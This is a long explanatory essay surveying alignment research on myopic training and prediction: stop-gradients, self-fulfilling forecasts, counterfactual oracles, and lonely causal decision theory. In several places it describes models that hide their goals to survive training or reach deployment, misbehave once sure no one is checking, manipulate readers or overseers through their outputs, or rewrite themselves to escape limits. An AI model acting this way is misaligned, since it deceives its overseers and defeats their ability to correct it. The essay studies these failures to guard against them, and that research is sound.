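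The paper compares this to a trader who can buy securities that pay $1 if some event happens. The trader buys every one that costs less than its honest estimate of the event's probability. It would then buy a few more at a loss if those purchases made the event more likely, because its earlier securities would gain value.

### Better scoring rules

Switching to the logarithmic score, the usual objective for training language models, reduces the misreport but does not eliminate it. Squared error allows a misreport of up to half the steepness of f, or 0.2 in the petrol example. The logarithmic score allows less than half as much and penalizes confident mistakes severely. With this score, a forecaster in the petrol example would publish about 0.06 while believing the probability to be about 0.12.

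The 2022 post also gives a family of rules that make the misreport as small as the designer likes, for questions with two possible outcomes. These rules need very uneven penalties. To keep the misreport within one percentage point in the petrol example, a small misreport has to be penalised about 485 million times as heavily when the actual probability is 0.75 as when it is 0.25. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) that every rule with such a tight guarantee has similarly uneven penalties. A model trained on one would probably be careless over much of the probability range. The paper also proves that with three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the misreport arbitrarily small, whatever its penalties.

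They then measured errors in a toy model with five outcomes and 1,000 randomly generated ways for the forecast to affect them, 948 of which ran to completion. The error was the straight-line distance between the reported list of five probabilities and the true one. On average, the best-scoring report was 0.10 from the truth and 0.15 from the fixed point. These errors are large enough to matter to users of the forecast, but their size depends entirely on how strongly outcomes in the model respond to forecasts. A real forecaster's influence on most questions is probably much weaker.

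### Learning with and without a stop-gradient

So far the forecaster has known that its forecasts affect the outcome and has used that influence. Whether training produces such a forecaster depends on how the updates work. Suppose a learner starts by publishing 0.5 in the petrol example, then repeatedly changes its forecast by a tenth of the slope of its loss, in the direction that lowers the loss.

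A learner with a stop-gradient treats the probability q as constant when it computes the slope, which is 2(p − q), or 1.2p − 0.2 after substituting for q. This is zero at p = 1/6. A learner without a stop-gradient differentiates the whole expression and gets 0.2 + 0.4p. That slope is positive for every possible forecast, so the learner keeps lowering its forecast until it reaches 0.

| Updates | Forecast with a stop-gradient | Forecast without one |
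|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.460 | 0.460 |
| 5 | 0.343 | 0.315 |
| 10 | 0.260 | 0.165 |
| 17 | 0.205 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.167 | 0 |

The first update is the same for both, so somebody watching only the start of training could not tell them apart.

Treutlein, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, gave the general result. For a strictly proper score S, a forecast p* is a fixed point exactly when

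p* = argmaxₚ S(p, f(p*))

This has the same form as Demski's condition for a Nash player, in which the first argument varies and the second is held fixed. The condition applies to an agent's reasoning as well as its training. A causal decision theorist that believes its forecast affects its score but not the state of the world can settle only at a fixed point. An evidential decision theorist would publish 0 in the petrol example.

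Ordinary training on a stream of events has the stop-gradient built in. After each event, the update asks how the score would have changed if the forecast had been different and the outcome the same. Training on historical data is similar, since no forecast can change the past. Other common methods lose the protection:

- A learner might try many different forecasts and keep a running average of the score each one earned. It would end up with something like the petrol table, and it would choose 0.
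- Policy gradients, a standard method in reinforcement learning, make high-scoring outputs more likely without holding the outcome fixed, so they also favour 0.
- A search over learning algorithms that keeps whichever has the lowest total loss prefers algorithms that exploit their influence.

*Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* also looks at prediction markets. A trader with a small share of the capital can barely move the market's forecast, so it has little to gain by misreporting. In the petrol example, a trader with 1% of the capital would misreport by at most 0.002 under squared error. Small shares would be a practical safeguard if one could be sure that the traders were separate and did not collude.

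As with myopic training in general, these results don't show that the trained model's own reasoning contains the stop-gradient. The paper acknowledges that the model may have learned a different objective.

### Predictors that do not recognise themselves

A predictor has to model its own influence to exploit it, so perhaps one that doesn't recognise itself is safe. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, considered a machine whose world model contains something called the Predict-O-Matic that seems to make accurate predictions. The machine need not identify that object with itself. If it doesn't, it would have no reason to think that its choice of answer changes anything.

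A follow-up post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, describes two ways such a machine could still arrive at a fixed point. The first is through simulation. To forecast a world that contains a Predict-O-Matic, the machine simulates that Predict-O-Matic, which simulates another, and so on until some innermost copy crashes or runs out of time. Suppose the innermost copy publishes 0 in the petrol example. The next copy out publishes 0.1, because its simulation gives that probability of a shortage. The copies after it publish 0.14, 0.156 and 0.162, getting closer to the fixed point of 1/6 with each layer, although no copy searches for it.

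The other way is repeated use. A commenter on Demski's story gave an example with two possible outcomes, A and B. B always happens when the machine predicts B, and still happens 1% of the time when it predicts A. The machine only copies the past, predicting B as often as B has happened before. If it predicts B with frequency f, B happens with frequency f + 0.01(1 − f), so the machine raises its own frequency to match. Starting from one half, the frequency takes about 390 such rounds to reach 99%, and eventually B happens nearly always.

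In the A and B example, the world drifts to B because of how people respond to the forecasts, not because B is easier to predict. The danger is then roughly the risk that a fixed point reached by accident is bad. This is somewhat reassuring, since most accidents are not catastrophes, but nobody has checked whether the fixed point is one people want.

### Choosing among several fixed points

A stop-gradient makes a learner's forecasts accurate, but when there are several fixed points it does not make the learner choose a good one. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly on the strength of the forecast. With p as the forecast probability of a run, the actual probability is

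f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

There are fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. All of them are honest, but a depositor would much prefer the first.

A learner with a stop-gradient ends at 0.1, with a sound bank, if it starts below 0.6, and at 0.9, with a probable run, if it starts above. The fixed point at 0.6 is unstable because f rises there by more than one point for each point of forecast, so small errors grow. *Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2021) studies this dependence on the starting point in a wider class of learning problems, and gives conditions under which a learner is sure to approach a particular equilibrium.

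A forecaster that accounts for its influence on the outcome would choose the forecast with the lowest expected loss. The expected squared error at a fixed point p is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at the middle fixed point and 0.09 at the other two. If the forecaster could publish only fixed points, it would be indifferent between forecasting a 10% and a 90% chance of a run. But it can publish any probability, and the best low forecast is about 0.03, with an expected loss of 0.078. The best forecast overall is 1, meaning that a run is certain. Publishing it raises the probability of a run to 0.946 and gives an expected loss of 0.054.

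The 2022 post proves that under any symmetric rule (one that treats the two outcomes alike) the more confident of two fixed points scores higher. It raises this as a concern on a larger scale, because the easiest worlds to predict may be ones in which people are dead or under a machine's control. An asymmetric rule can reward making one chosen outcome more likely. A designer could use such a rule to favour sound banks, but would have to specify in advance which outcome is better for every question, which a forecaster with no goals was meant to make unnecessary.

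### Hypotheses that win by spoiling the question

In Demski's parable, the predictor may also resemble a prediction market rather than a single agent, with many hypotheses or sub-networks competing for influence inside it. Traders in a market can profit by betting on an event and then making it happen. The last essay in the sequence, *Bayesian Evolving-to-Extinction*, applies this idea to Bayesian updating, which increases a hypothesis's weight in proportion to the probability it gave to what happened.

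Demski had argued that a hypothesis gains no advantage from manipulation because free-riders share the benefit, but this holds only if the manipulation makes the question easier. Bayesian updating compares hypotheses only with each other, so a hypothesis can gain by making the question harder, as long as it becomes even harder for the others, much as a gene can spread by harming its rivals.

Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight, and both normally give a probability of 0.9 to what happens. One of them starts wording the machine's answers so that readers react erratically, in ways it can partly foresee. It now gives 0.6 to what happens, and the other gives 0.5. Both predict worse than before, but the ratio of the manipulative hypothesis's weight to the other's grows by a factor of 1.2 with every question. It has 86% of the weight after ten questions and 99% after 25, by which point the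 machine as a whole gives about 0.6 to what happens, down from 0.9.

The spoiler never plans beyond the current question, so myopia about time doesn't exclude it. The mechanism needs a hypothesis with enough weight to affect what the machine publishes, and a way for that hypothesis to cause trouble that it can predict and competing hypotheses can't. A hypothesis that begins with a tiny weight has little effect on the answer, so the argument is strongest for machines in which a few large components already dominate.

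### Krueger's unit tests

The work above consisted of arguments and calculations, but Krueger and colleagues had meanwhile run experiments on whether learners pick up incentives that their designers meant to hide. They call an incentive "present" if acting on it would raise the score, and "revealed" if the learner would come to act on it given enough capacity and training. A myopic training procedure leaves the incentive to change future inputs in place but is meant to keep it hidden.

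They built two small tests. In the first, a learner predicts two numbers in each round. The second number is random noise around 0 with a variance of 1, so the best guess is 0. But if the learner guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops varying in the next round, which makes it easier to predict. Guessing just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round. The learner passes if it keeps guessing near 0.

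The second test is the prisoner's dilemma against the learner's own previous move, which has these rewards:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

A learner passes if it defects.

Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent on the first test and with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, on the second nearly always passed. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, without changing the reward or the inner learning rule. It trains many learners side by side, and after every T steps it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With large populations (the team tried 10, 100 and 1,000 learners) and short intervals, the learners often failed both tests.

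The team found two reasons. First, an outer loop can select for results over a longer period than the inner learner optimises for. When they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised total reward over the last T steps, the learners cooperated only if T was more than 1. But population-based training caused failures even at T = 1. The second reason is that selection picks up the correlation between cooperating now and having cooperated before, with no foresight involved. A learner that switches to defection among cooperators earns ½ in the next round, then −½ in every round after that because it now faces its own defection, while the cooperators keep earning 0. Selection may copy the defector during its one good round, but it soon favours the cooperators.

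Q-learning relies on the same correlation but has no outer loop. Of all 30 runs, 10 learned to cooperate most of the time, and the behaviour persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. The researchers started each learner from a state of past cooperation and gave it one invented memory of having defected and lost half a point. Without these, the learners always learned to defect, so the result is weak evidence of how often such cooperation would arise in practice.

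### Context swapping

The proposed remedy was context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to a competitor, so cooperating no longer gives it an advantage in the outer loop. Context swapping brought both tests back to nearly the level of the plain learners, and in the Q-learning runs it prevented cooperation from ever becoming the majority choice. With a population of 10 and an interval of one step, however, learners still cooperated as much as 20% of the time.

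The remedy did not work in the more realistic test, which simulated a news site with ten types of user, ten types of article, and a recommender that learned to predict clicks. Showing an article to one type of user made that type more interested in similar articles, and users who disliked what they saw tended to leave. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner and changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. It caused more change than plain training only when the recommender's accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that a learner has to be fairly accurate before it can respond to this incentive.

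Context swapping hardly affected the amount of change here. Krueger and colleagues explain that the copies of the site drift apart as their users change, so the best behaviour in one copy may be wrong in the next. This seriously limits the method, since most real environments are more like the news site than the prisoner's dilemma. The simulation is also limited because the team wrote the rules by which articles change users. The experiment can therefore show that an outer loop speeds up the change, but not that real recommenders behave this way.

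Checking the inner learning rule is therefore not enough to ensure that training is myopic. A developer who trains several versions of a model and keeps the best is running an outer loop, though a weak one when there are only a handful of versions and one round of selection.

Later tests are narrower and measure where a given algorithm settles when its forecasts affect the data. Performative prediction, a branch of machine learning that began in 2020, studies this question. It calls a fixed point "performatively stable" and the choice that takes the forecast's influence into account "performatively optimal". Its usual cases are models retrained on data that their own earlier decisions have changed, as when a bank's lending rules change who applies. The field often aims for the optimal point, whereas Oesterheld and colleagues want the stable one because it is honest. *The Decoupled Risk Landscape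 in Performative Prediction* (2025) comes with a software library that implements earlier algorithms so that researchers can compare them on the same examples. Such comparisons show which algorithms in effect contain a stop-gradient, but they do not involve models that could work out their own influence and decide what to do about it.

### Oracles that nobody reads

According to the stop-gradient post, the safest predictors would forecast only what they cannot influence. Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, and his co-author O'Rorke had worked out a way to arrange this in 2017. Their proposal, known as the counterfactual oracle, concerned oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions.

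Before anybody reads an answer, a random device decides whether anybody will. With a small probability ε, say 1%, it hides the answer. The operators wait to see what happens and score the answer against that. Otherwise people read the answer and use it, and the oracle receives a constant score c whatever it wrote. If q₀ is the probability of the event when nobody reads the answer, the oracle's expected score is

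ε × S(p, q₀) + (1 − ε) × c

The answer p appears only in the first term, where nobody reads it, so it has no influence. The best answer is therefore q₀, however small ε is, and even if the oracle understands exactly how people would react to a false answer.

The drawback is that the oracle answers a different question from the one its readers usually care about. Suppose the chance of a petrol shortage is 0.3 when nobody publishes a forecast. The oracle forecasts 0.3, people read it, and in the earlier example the probability becomes 0.22. The forecast was correct for a world in which it was never published. This is fine for a warning, since the reader wants to know what will happen if nobody acts. It is much less useful when the answer is meant to influence what happens. If someone asks the oracle which plan they will carry out after consulting it, it can predict only what they would have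 done without it.

Feedback is also scarce. If the device hides one answer in a hundred, getting 1,000 scored answers takes 100,000 questions, and the scored answers are the ones hidden from users. Hiding answers more often speeds up learning but leaves fewer answers to use. When the question is about a disaster, hiding the answer could mean withholding a correct warning and waiting to see whether the disaster happens.

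The scheme also depends on myopia. An oracle that considers only its current score gains nothing by manipulating the people who read its answer, because every answer they read earns c. Hiding an answer stops that answer from influencing the outcome that determines its score. But an oracle that cares about its later scores could use the 99 answers that people read to raise its score on the one they don't, for example by persuading its operators to ask easier questions. Somebody would still have to verify that the oracle was short-sighted.

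## Early 2021: how short-sighted goals can still produce far-sighted behaviour

Demski had pointed out in 2019 that an agent stops being myopic if it starts making its separate decisions as though they were bargaining with each other. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Mark Xu, an alignment researcher, and Evan Hubinger explained how this could happen and described several other ways a short-sighted goal could produce patient behaviour. They assumed an agent that wants only the reward of its present episode and has a discount factor of exactly zero.

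Their test case was the button, which gives +1 now and −10 in the next episode. They wanted the agent to press it every time. One reader found it odd that an action could change the reward in another episode, since episodes are supposed to be separate. A reply in the comments explained that the test breaks this separation on purpose, because doing so can expose far-sightedness that would otherwise stay hidden. Krueger and colleagues had based their prisoner's dilemma test on the same idea.

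### Agents that reason alike

The agent in each episode can't undo the penalty its predecessor caused by pressing, but it would agree to a deal in which it refrains if and only if its predecessor refrained. If everyone keeps the deal, each agent gets 0. If everyone presses, each gets 1 − 10 = −9. The agent therefore gains 9 from the deal within its own episode, regardless of the discount factor.

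Agents in different episodes can't negotiate, but they may still be able to coordinate through superrationality, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's term for choosing as if agents who reason alike will choose alike. If the same network acts in every episode, an agent that decides to refrain can expect that its predecessor refrained too. Xu and Hubinger concluded that even an agent that would never trade utility now for utility later might accept this reasoning and refrain.

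The agents' choices don't have to match perfectly. If a is the probability that the predecessor pressed given that this agent presses, and b is the probability that it pressed given that this agent refrains, then pressing is worth 1 − 10a and refraining is worth −10b. Refraining is therefore better whenever a − b is more than 0.1. The agent would also refrain if its discount factor were above 0.1, so a modest correlation with its predecessor has the same effect as a modest concern for the future. If the penalty were 1,000, a − b would only have to exceed a tenth of a percentage point.

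Some kinds of knowledge would break the link between an agent's choice and its predecessor's. An agent that has already seen whether it received the −10 knows what its predecessor did, so its own choice tells it nothing more. An evidential reasoner would then press, just as it would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if it could see the million, though an updateless one would still refrain. Knowing its place in the sequence can also lead an agent to press. The first agent has no predecessor, so it presses. If the second knows that it is second, it can work this out, so it expects the penalty whatever it does and presses too, and so on along the chain. The argument for refraining is strongest for agents that don't know where they are in the sequence.

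Applying this to deception requires identifying a payoff large enough to make hiding a goal worthwhile. Xu and Hubinger suggested continued existence, because a model that shows its real goal might receive a large update that replaces it. They also suggested deployment, which they thought was improbable for any one model but hugely valuable. Suppose that a model loses 1 unit of value by hiding its goal in a training episode, that a deployed model with its goal intact gains V units, and that one episode in a million is in deployment. A model that can't tell which kind of episode it is in, and expects its copies to choose as it does, gains from hiding its goal if V is more than about a million.

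That is a lot to gain from a single episode, and a short-sighted model values only one. But the required V could be much lower. A popular model may handle more conversations in deployment than it saw in training, and if half of all episodes are in deployment, V only has to be more than 1.

### Not knowing which moment it is

An agent can also refrain without thinking about correlations. Xu and Hubinger changed the button so that pressing gives −10 to all agents after timestep 1,000. An agent that knows it is at timestep 5 presses the button, while one that knows it is at timestep 1,500 refrains for the short-sighted reason that it would immediately receive the penalty itself.

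If the agent gives probability p to being past timestep 1,000, pressing is worth 1 − 10p, so it refrains when p is above 10%. This is the formula for the original button with p in place of the discount factor. An agent with a discount factor of zero can therefore still behave as if it had a positive one, because it is uncertain about its own position. If it thinks every timestep is equally likely, it refrains once the sequence is at least 1,112 steps long, even if it is at the first one. This is an example of anthropic uncertainty, an agent's uncertainty about which moment, copy or situation it is in.

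Their other example has two short-sighted players, Alice and Bob, in a prisoner's dilemma. Alice's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Alice defects | 2, −1 | −1, −1 |

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the game swaps their actions, so that Alice gets the reward for what Bob tried to do and vice versa. Each player's expected payoff is then the average of the two numbers in the cell:

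| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Alice defects | 0.5, 0.5 | −1, −1 |

In the second table, a player gets a higher payoff by cooperating whether the other player cooperates (1 against 0.5) or defects (0.5 against −1), so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium.

Defection is only weakly dominant in the first table, so the game isn't quite a standard prisoner's dilemma. Alice does better by defecting if Bob cooperates, but if Bob defects she gets −1 either way. This doesn't affect the result, because if mutual defection gave 0 instead of −1, defection would be strictly better in the first table and cooperation would still be strictly better in the second. The chance of a swap can also be lower than 50%. With these payoffs, any chance above one third makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does.

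Xu and Hubinger compared this to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose the rules of a society without knowing who they will be in it. Selfish people would choose fairly generous rules because they might end up needing them. The game involves no future, so it is an example of myopia only if one accepts Xu and Hubinger's intuition that defecting is the more myopic act.

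They applied this to deception in one sentence, saying that a model unsure whether it is in training or deployment might deceive because the expected benefit exceeds the expected loss. For example, suppose a model immediately gains 5 by misbehaving in deployment but immediately loses 10 by misbehaving in training, where somebody is checking. If it gives probability q to being in training, misbehaving is worth 5(1 − q) − 10q, or 5 − 15q, so it behaves well as long as q is above one third. It would start misbehaving once it found convincing evidence that nobody was checking, such as the factors of RSA-2048. This model never gives up anything now for a later gain, but testers would see the same good behaviour from it as from a patient deceiver.

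It is harder to explain with anthropic uncertainty why a model would accept a loss to avoid an update. With the changed button, a late agent's press hurts that same agent. But a deployed model that misbehaves may trigger no update, and a model in training is updated only after its episode ends. A short-sighted model that counts only the effects of its own act therefore gains nothing by avoiding an update, whether it is in training or deployed. To accept the loss, it would also have to reason superrationally that, if it is deployed, it kept its goal and reached deployment only because the model in training made the same choice.

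### Paying for having been allowed to exist

Counterfactual mugging is a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov posed on LessWrong in 2009. A reliable predictor tosses a coin, tells you it landed tails, and asks for $100. It says that on heads it would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted you would pay on tails. Paying gets you nothing now, but before the toss, being someone who pays has an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100). Agents that follow updateless or functional decision theory pay, while those that follow causal or evidential decision theory keep the money.

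Xu and Hubinger built a version with two buttons. STOP gives the agent +1 and ends the environment, so there are no later agents. DEFERENCE gives the agent -1 and the previous episode's agent +10. Because the +10 counts toward the earlier episode, the earlier agent can pursue it without caring about the future.

An agent in this situation might reason that it already exists and should take the +1. But its past self may be simulating it to decide whether to let it exist. If so, pressing DEFERENCE gives the past self +10 and makes the agent more likely to exist. If each agent must press one of the two buttons, DEFERENCE is worth −1 + 10d, where d is the chance that the next agent also defers. This is more than the +1 from STOP when d is above 20%. Each agent would let a deferring successor exist and prevent one that stops. A full simulation may not be necessary, because an agent could reason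 about what its successor will do.

The worry was that a deployed model might consider whether it would exist if it were not the kind of model that defers to earlier versions of itself. It might then decide to serve their values, especially if it could do so partially without giving up much of its own goal. For example, an early version might have had the goal of producing paperclips and behaved well in training. The deployed version cares only about the current conversation, but it nudges users towards buying paperclips in return for the early version letting it come into existence. Checking how far ahead the deployed version's goal reaches would not reveal the problem.

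This is the most speculative of the failures. Gradient descent chooses a network's successor, and the earlier version can influence the result only through its behaviour. That version would also have to predict what the successor would do after many more updates. A more realistic case is a model that can't tell a test from deployment. A test resembles the simulation because developers use it to decide whether the deployed model will exist. A model that accepts the mugging therefore has a reason to behave well whenever it might be in a test.

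### Myopic about what?

So far the agent's goal has been reward, but an agent can pursue any goal myopically. An agent that myopically pursues the goal "do not press the button" refrains every time, without making deals or being uncertain about where it is.

Any sequence of actions fits some myopic utility function. For each episode, the function can assign 1 to the action the agent took and 0 to every other action. An agent that maximises only its present utility will then repeat the sequence exactly. The deceptive robot in the grid example goes to corner A twice and then to corner B three times, and a myopic robot with such a utility function would do the same. Xu and Hubinger concluded that knowing a model is myopic is never enough to guarantee that it is safe.

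Their more realistic example is a model with the goal "do well at SGD" (stochastic gradient descent, which updates a network on small random batches of examples). A model that myopically pursued this goal would do well in training but could still be unsafe. It would behave well as long as it thought it might be in training, but once it was sure that training had ended, its goal would give it no reason to.

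The authors thought such models were unlikely in practice. The goal seems more complicated than most reasonable training objectives, and they didn't expect training to reach it through small steps that each improve performance. They may well be right, but their argument depends on which goals training tends to find, and myopia was attractive partly because an inspector would not have to settle that question.

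The authors also had to change their example of a safe myopic agent. They had written that a model that myopically maximises a human's approval is safe in theory, because a human would approve only safe actions. One commenter called this obviously unsafe, and another doubted that the claim held once the model optimised with superhuman skill. The authors replaced that example with a model that imitates a human. They thought imitation might be the safer goal, although the two goals might produce very similar behaviour.

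Xu and Hubinger suggested removing an approval-seeker's incentive to tamper with its overseer by decoupling the action from the approval, so that the action doesn't affect the state of mind in which the overseer judges it. They cited a method from Uesato, Kumar and colleagues in which the overseer gives feedback on queries about actions. Complete decoupling is impossible because the overseer has to learn something about an action to judge it, and whatever they learn affects their state of mind.

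An overseer with less information also has worse judgement. In an example adapted from the researcher Richard Ngo, an agent plans to write a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. An overseer who reads the propaganda may be won over and approve it, but one who doesn't read it can't tell how the novel will affect its readers. If the overseer rejects whatever they can't judge, the agent can only take actions with immediate, easily explained benefits, and it will lose out to less restricted agents.

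### A decision theory that is dumb on purpose

Xu and Hubinger thought that most of these problems arise because the agent is "too smart". They proposed looking for a "dumb decision theory", or DDT, that would reject the clever arguments. This would be a second kind of myopia, separate from a short time horizon. They wanted a DDT agent to meet five demands, and they compared these with causal decision theory (CDT):

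| Demand on the agent | Does a CDT agent meet it? |
|---|---|
| Always defect against copies of itself in a prisoner's dilemma, and take both boxes in Newcomb's problem | yes |
| Always try to cheat on acausal trades, by pretending to accept and then going back on the deal | yes |
| Never reason about anthropic uncertainty, and always think it knows who it is | possibly |
| Never accept a counterfactual mugging | yes |
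| Never turn itself into a non-DDT agent or create one | no |

The LessWrong reference page *Acausal Trade* describes a trade in which two agents benefit by each predicting what the other wants and doing it, even if they can't communicate or affect each other. The deal between button agents is an example. An agent can cheat reliably only if it can't commit itself in advance. Xu and Hubinger thought Stuart Armstrong's work on stopping oracles from making such trades might help here.

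The Counterfactual Mugging Poker Game illustrates the requirement about muggings. Player A receives a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it. Player B then names a probability p that the card is high, and A loses p² dollars. If A shows a low card, it loses nothing that round. But if A always shows low cards, B knows that a hidden card is high, so A loses $1 every time it has one, or 50 cents a round on average. If A never shows a card, B says one half and A loses 25 cents a round. A DDT agent always shows its low cards, so it takes the larger average loss.

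CDT only "possibly" meets the demand about anthropic uncertainty because it is a rule for choosing given one's beliefs, and it doesn't determine which moment or copy an agent should believe it is. The agent that refrains because it might be past timestep 1,000 is still following CDT.

The failure on the last demand is more surprising. Suppose a CDT agent learns today that tomorrow a predictor who is right 99% of the time will study it and fill the boxes in Newcomb's problem. If the agent doesn't change, it will take both boxes and can expect $11,000. If it rewrites itself today to take one box, the predictor will see this, and the agent can expect $990,000. Rewriting itself causes a gain of $979,000, so CDT recommends it. Xu and Hubinger expected CDT agents to also rewrite themselves to accept acausal trades and counterfactual muggings, because agents with updateless or functional decision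 theory get more utility in many decision problems.

This danger is smaller for an agent that is also time-limited, because it would rewrite itself only if the change helped before the current episode ended. An agent with long episodes could still have reason to rewrite itself, and a single rewrite would be enough to remove its myopia. Hubinger had already worried in 2019 that a model with a verified stop-gradient might build a planner without one.

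### Whether anyone could build it

One commenter, writing about acausal trade, thought DDT might be the best available option but felt "a sense of doom" about a plan that depends on keeping AIs dumb in some ways as they become more capable than people in others. They compared it to wrestlers holding a crocodile's mouth shut, which works because the muscles that open its jaws are much weaker than the ones that close them. The reply was that a DDT agent is dumb only by our standards, and that it might think agents that trade acausally give up utility for no reason. The person replying conceded that updateless agents would get more utility in the decision problems that agents actually meet.

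The commenter's more specific objection was about anthropic uncertainty. An agent that always thinks it knows who it is might be certain that it is in a simulation. To be safe, it would have to believe something like that it is on a planet where life appeared naturally, and that no intelligence arranged the humans who made it, apart from the ordinary influence of parents and governments. The commenter doubted that anybody can shape an AI's beliefs that precisely, and guessed that making an agent follow dumb decision theory (DDT) would be about as hard as aligning it.

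Xu and Hubinger had mentioned a possible shortcut, from work by Cohen and colleagues, in which an agent plans using only the world model it considers most probable. In the changed button example, such an agent would ignore a 30% chance of being past timestep 1,000 and press the button. The commenter pointed out that this doesn't help if the agent thinks it is probably in a simulation. In effect, the shortcut raises the threshold for not pressing from 10% to 50%. The reply agreed that it doesn't help much.

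A later comment gives a more hopeful view of training. According to it, policy-gradient reinforcement learning already gives reward-seeking models an incentive to defect in prisoner's dilemmas and counterfactual muggings. The same would apply to Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem in which a driver will rescue you from the desert only if they can tell that you will pay them once you reach town, when paying no longer helps you. With the button, for example, pressing earns 1 more than refraining in the current episode, whatever the previous agent did. If the previous and current agents' choices are independent draws from the same policy, the −10 is equally likely whether the current agent presses or refrains, so the updates strengthen pressing.

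The commenter made an exception for training that selects whole policies, such as the population-based training that Krueger and colleagues tested. Such training may favour models that cooperate with their own copies.

Some experiments support the comment. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that early attempts to train small networks together in social dilemmas, with no network accounting for the others' learning, produced greedy strategies. But *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that under broad conditions Q-learners that play against themselves learn to cooperate, using a policy that repeats a move that went well and changes one that went badly. Because the players in this repeated game respond to earlier moves, the proof doesn't show that Q-learners would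 cooperate with a copy in a single round, but it does show that training each agent on its own reward doesn't always lead to defection.

The commenter was least confident about two of the five demands. One concerns anthropic capture, in which a model comes to think it is probably in a simulation run by some powerful party and acts to please whoever runs it. Training would have to teach the model to ignore such thoughts, but the commenter guessed that pleasing the imagined simulators and earning the training reward would usually call for the same actions, in which case training would put little or no pressure on the model to stop. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) raises a related worry, that outsiders might be able to sway reward-seeking models with incentives, without infiltrating the developer.

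The commenter also saw no guarantee that a model would keep its decision theory, because long-term values seem likely to prevail once a model reasons at length. Hubinger was more optimistic in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI* (November 2021). He wrote that problems of this kind "are really not that hard to solve" and offered lonely causal decision theory as a proof of concept. This theory changes what an agent believes its action can influence.

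## August 2021: lonely causal decision theory

Hubinger and Xu had found that causal decision theory (CDT) met only some of their five requirements for a "dumb" decision theory. In August 2021, Hubinger and another alignment researcher, Adam Shimi, proposed an altered version called lonely causal decision theory (LCDT). An LCDT agent chooses as if its actions cannot influence any agent's decisions, including its own later ones.

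*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, by Shimi and Hubinger, starts from the difficulty of defining deception. A definition precise enough to catch every trick would need a detailed account of what people want, which is close to the whole alignment problem. Overseers might also be unable to apply it. For example, a painting AI could probably plagiarise a picture more easily than its overseers could detect the plagiarism. Shimi and Hubinger therefore looked for a restriction that rules out more than deception but is easier to state, and they thought myopia might be one. They judged Demski's definitions too weak to prevent deception. They weren't satisfied with a time limit either, because one that is too short makes the AI useless and one that is too long gives it time to deceive people.

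LCDT restricts whom an agent can try to influence but doesn't limit how far ahead it looks. The robot in the grid example goes to corner A because that changes what its trainers do to it, and therefore how it behaves in later episodes. An LCDT robot would ignore both effects and walk straight to B.

### How an LCDT agent chooses

LCDT uses the causal influence diagrams described earlier, with one addition. Every node that represents an agent's decision carries a tag, whether the agent is a person, another AI or the same AI at a later time. The procedure has four steps:

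1. Take the causal diagram of the situation, with agents' decisions tagged.
2. Find every path of arrows from the present decision to another tagged decision, and delete the last arrow on each path.
3. Each decision that has lost an arrow now lacks an input. Fill the gap with a fixed prior, meaning the probabilities that the agent gives to its own possible actions before it chooses.
4. Choose the action with the best causal effects in the altered diagram, as CDT would.

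In the petrol example, publishing a forecast p makes the probability of a shortage 0.1 + 0.4p. Arrows run from the forecast to the drivers' decisions, from those decisions to the shortage, and from the shortage to the forecaster's score. Another arrow runs directly from the forecast to the score. A CDT forecaster that knows all this publishes 0.

An LCDT forecaster deletes the arrow from its forecast to the drivers' decisions. Suppose its prior over its own forecast averages 0.3. It then assumes that drivers are reacting to 0.3 whatever it publishes, so it calculates and publishes a shortage probability of 0.22. If each published forecast becomes its next prior, it publishes 0.188, then 0.175, and approaches the fixed point of 1/6. Deleting the arrow in the agent's reasoning works much like a stop-gradient in training.

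Shimi and Hubinger said they didn't know how an agent should compute the prior. They noted that the prior affects the agent's choice only if the agent can influence something without going through other agents, and an agent further down the diagram also influences it. The petrol example meets both conditions, but none of their own test problems meets both.

Koen Holtman, who had designed agents that plan in deliberately altered models of the world, restated the procedure in a long comment. The agent copies its accurate world model, deletes the arrows in the copy, uses the copy to plan, and then carries out the plan in the real world. Holtman connected this to work by Tom Everitt and others on causal influence diagrams, in which removing a path removes the agent's incentive to control whatever lies at the end of it. He also compared LCDT with the counterfactual oracle, which breaks the first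 link in the chain from an AI's output to a human decision, whereas LCDT breaks the last.

B stays accurate, so an LCDT agent can keep learning how people react to it. The agent ignores that knowledge only when choosing an action.

### The test problems

Xu and Hubinger had tested decision theories on puzzles such as Newcomb's problem. Shimi and Hubinger found that these puzzles made it hard to see how much capability an agent gives up for safety, so they wrote small problems that resemble training. The utility in these problems is the agent's own, not the reward.

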